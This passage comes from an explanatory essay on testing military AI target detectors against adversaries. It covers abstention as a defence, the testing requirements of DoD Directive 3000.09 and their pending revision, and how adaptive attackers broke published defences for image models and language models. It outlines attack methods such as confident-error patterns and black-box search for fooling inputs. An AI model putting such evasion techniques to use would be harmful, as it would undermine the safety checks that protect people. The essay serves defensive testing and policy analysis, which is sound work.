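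A model can also abstain, passing a picture to a person when its confidence is low. This helped in the camouflage experiment by Yang's group, but no attacker had altered those pictures. Abstention should help against crude tricks that make a truck look unlike anything in the training data, as long as the detector notices an object at all. If it takes the truck for background, it has no uncertain detection to pass on. Abstention is a weak defence against computed patterns, because the attacker can aim for a confident error. In 2017, Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for recognising attacked pictures and got past all of them. An enemy could also try to make the model abstain as often as possible, to overload the operators with doubtful pictures.

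None of these experiments included an opponent trying to deceive the person and the machine together. There seems to be no published experiment of that kind with military images, so the case for each arrangement rests on arithmetic and on findings from medicine, luggage and meals.

### What US policy asks of a test

The main American rule on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, while semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected.

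Tests of both kinds must provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must design any AI in the weapon to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and confirm in tests that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI on new data. After the weapon enters service, they must keep watching for changes that call for more testing. The directive lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure.

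The directive gives false alarms more weight than misses. It defines minimising failures as reducing "unintended engagements" to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. Flying past a striped truck counts as a failure under this definition, but the rules exist mainly to prevent failures such as a drone attacking a school bus.

Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A modified version needs new approval if the countermeasures it is likely to meet are substantially different. If the enemy changes its paint but the weapon stays the same, this rule doesn't apply, and the army depends on its own monitoring to notice the change. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing but not senior approval, even if their software picks out the targets that the operator chooses from.

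The Department of Defense's directive sets no pass mark for attacked inputs and doesn't require the people who play the enemy in tests to be independent of the developer. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which could leave out software that only screens footage for analysts, where a miss is hardest to notice. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition of autonomous weapons that would include software that can select targets and direct the weapons that strike them.

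These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. No revised text seems to have become public by early December. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a fast revision shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

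A detector that has to handle a new paint scheme every month needs fast updates, but the present directive requires tests after every change to make sure that it hasn't damaged the weapon's safety features. Cutting those tests would help the detector keep up with striped paint, but would risk fielding a model that has learned to attack anything striped.

### What a motivated opponent finds

Unlike an ordinary test, which uses randomly chosen pictures, an opponent looks for ones that will fool the system and keeps trying after each failed attempt. Such opponents found KataGo's weakness to rings and the DARPA detector's weakness to somersaults, which an average score would not have revealed.

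A defence also has to be tested against an opponent who knows about it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences recently accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven worked mainly by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, without removing the model's errors. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve newer defences for language models. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

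Such a search doesn't need gradients. Reznik and colleagues used only the models' outputs, trying 22 pictures at a time for up to 500 rounds, or at most 11,000 pictures per run. Before putting a new detector on any drone, an army could adapt this method to look for scenes on which the old and new detectors disagree, and ask people which one is right. The army would need an image generator that can depict vehicles as they look from above.

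Testers should attack the whole team as well as the model, and give the opponents as much time to study the analysts as to study the software. They would then record misses and false alarms separately, along with the effort each successful trick took and the time defenders needed to notice it. The time to notice matters a great deal in practice, because defenders can't brief analysts or retrain the model in response to a trick until someone has noticed it.

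If opponents try 100 independent tricks against a defence and none works, we can be 95% confident that tricks of that kind succeed less than about 3% of the time. This estimate doesn't cover other kinds of tricks, which the next opponent may well try.
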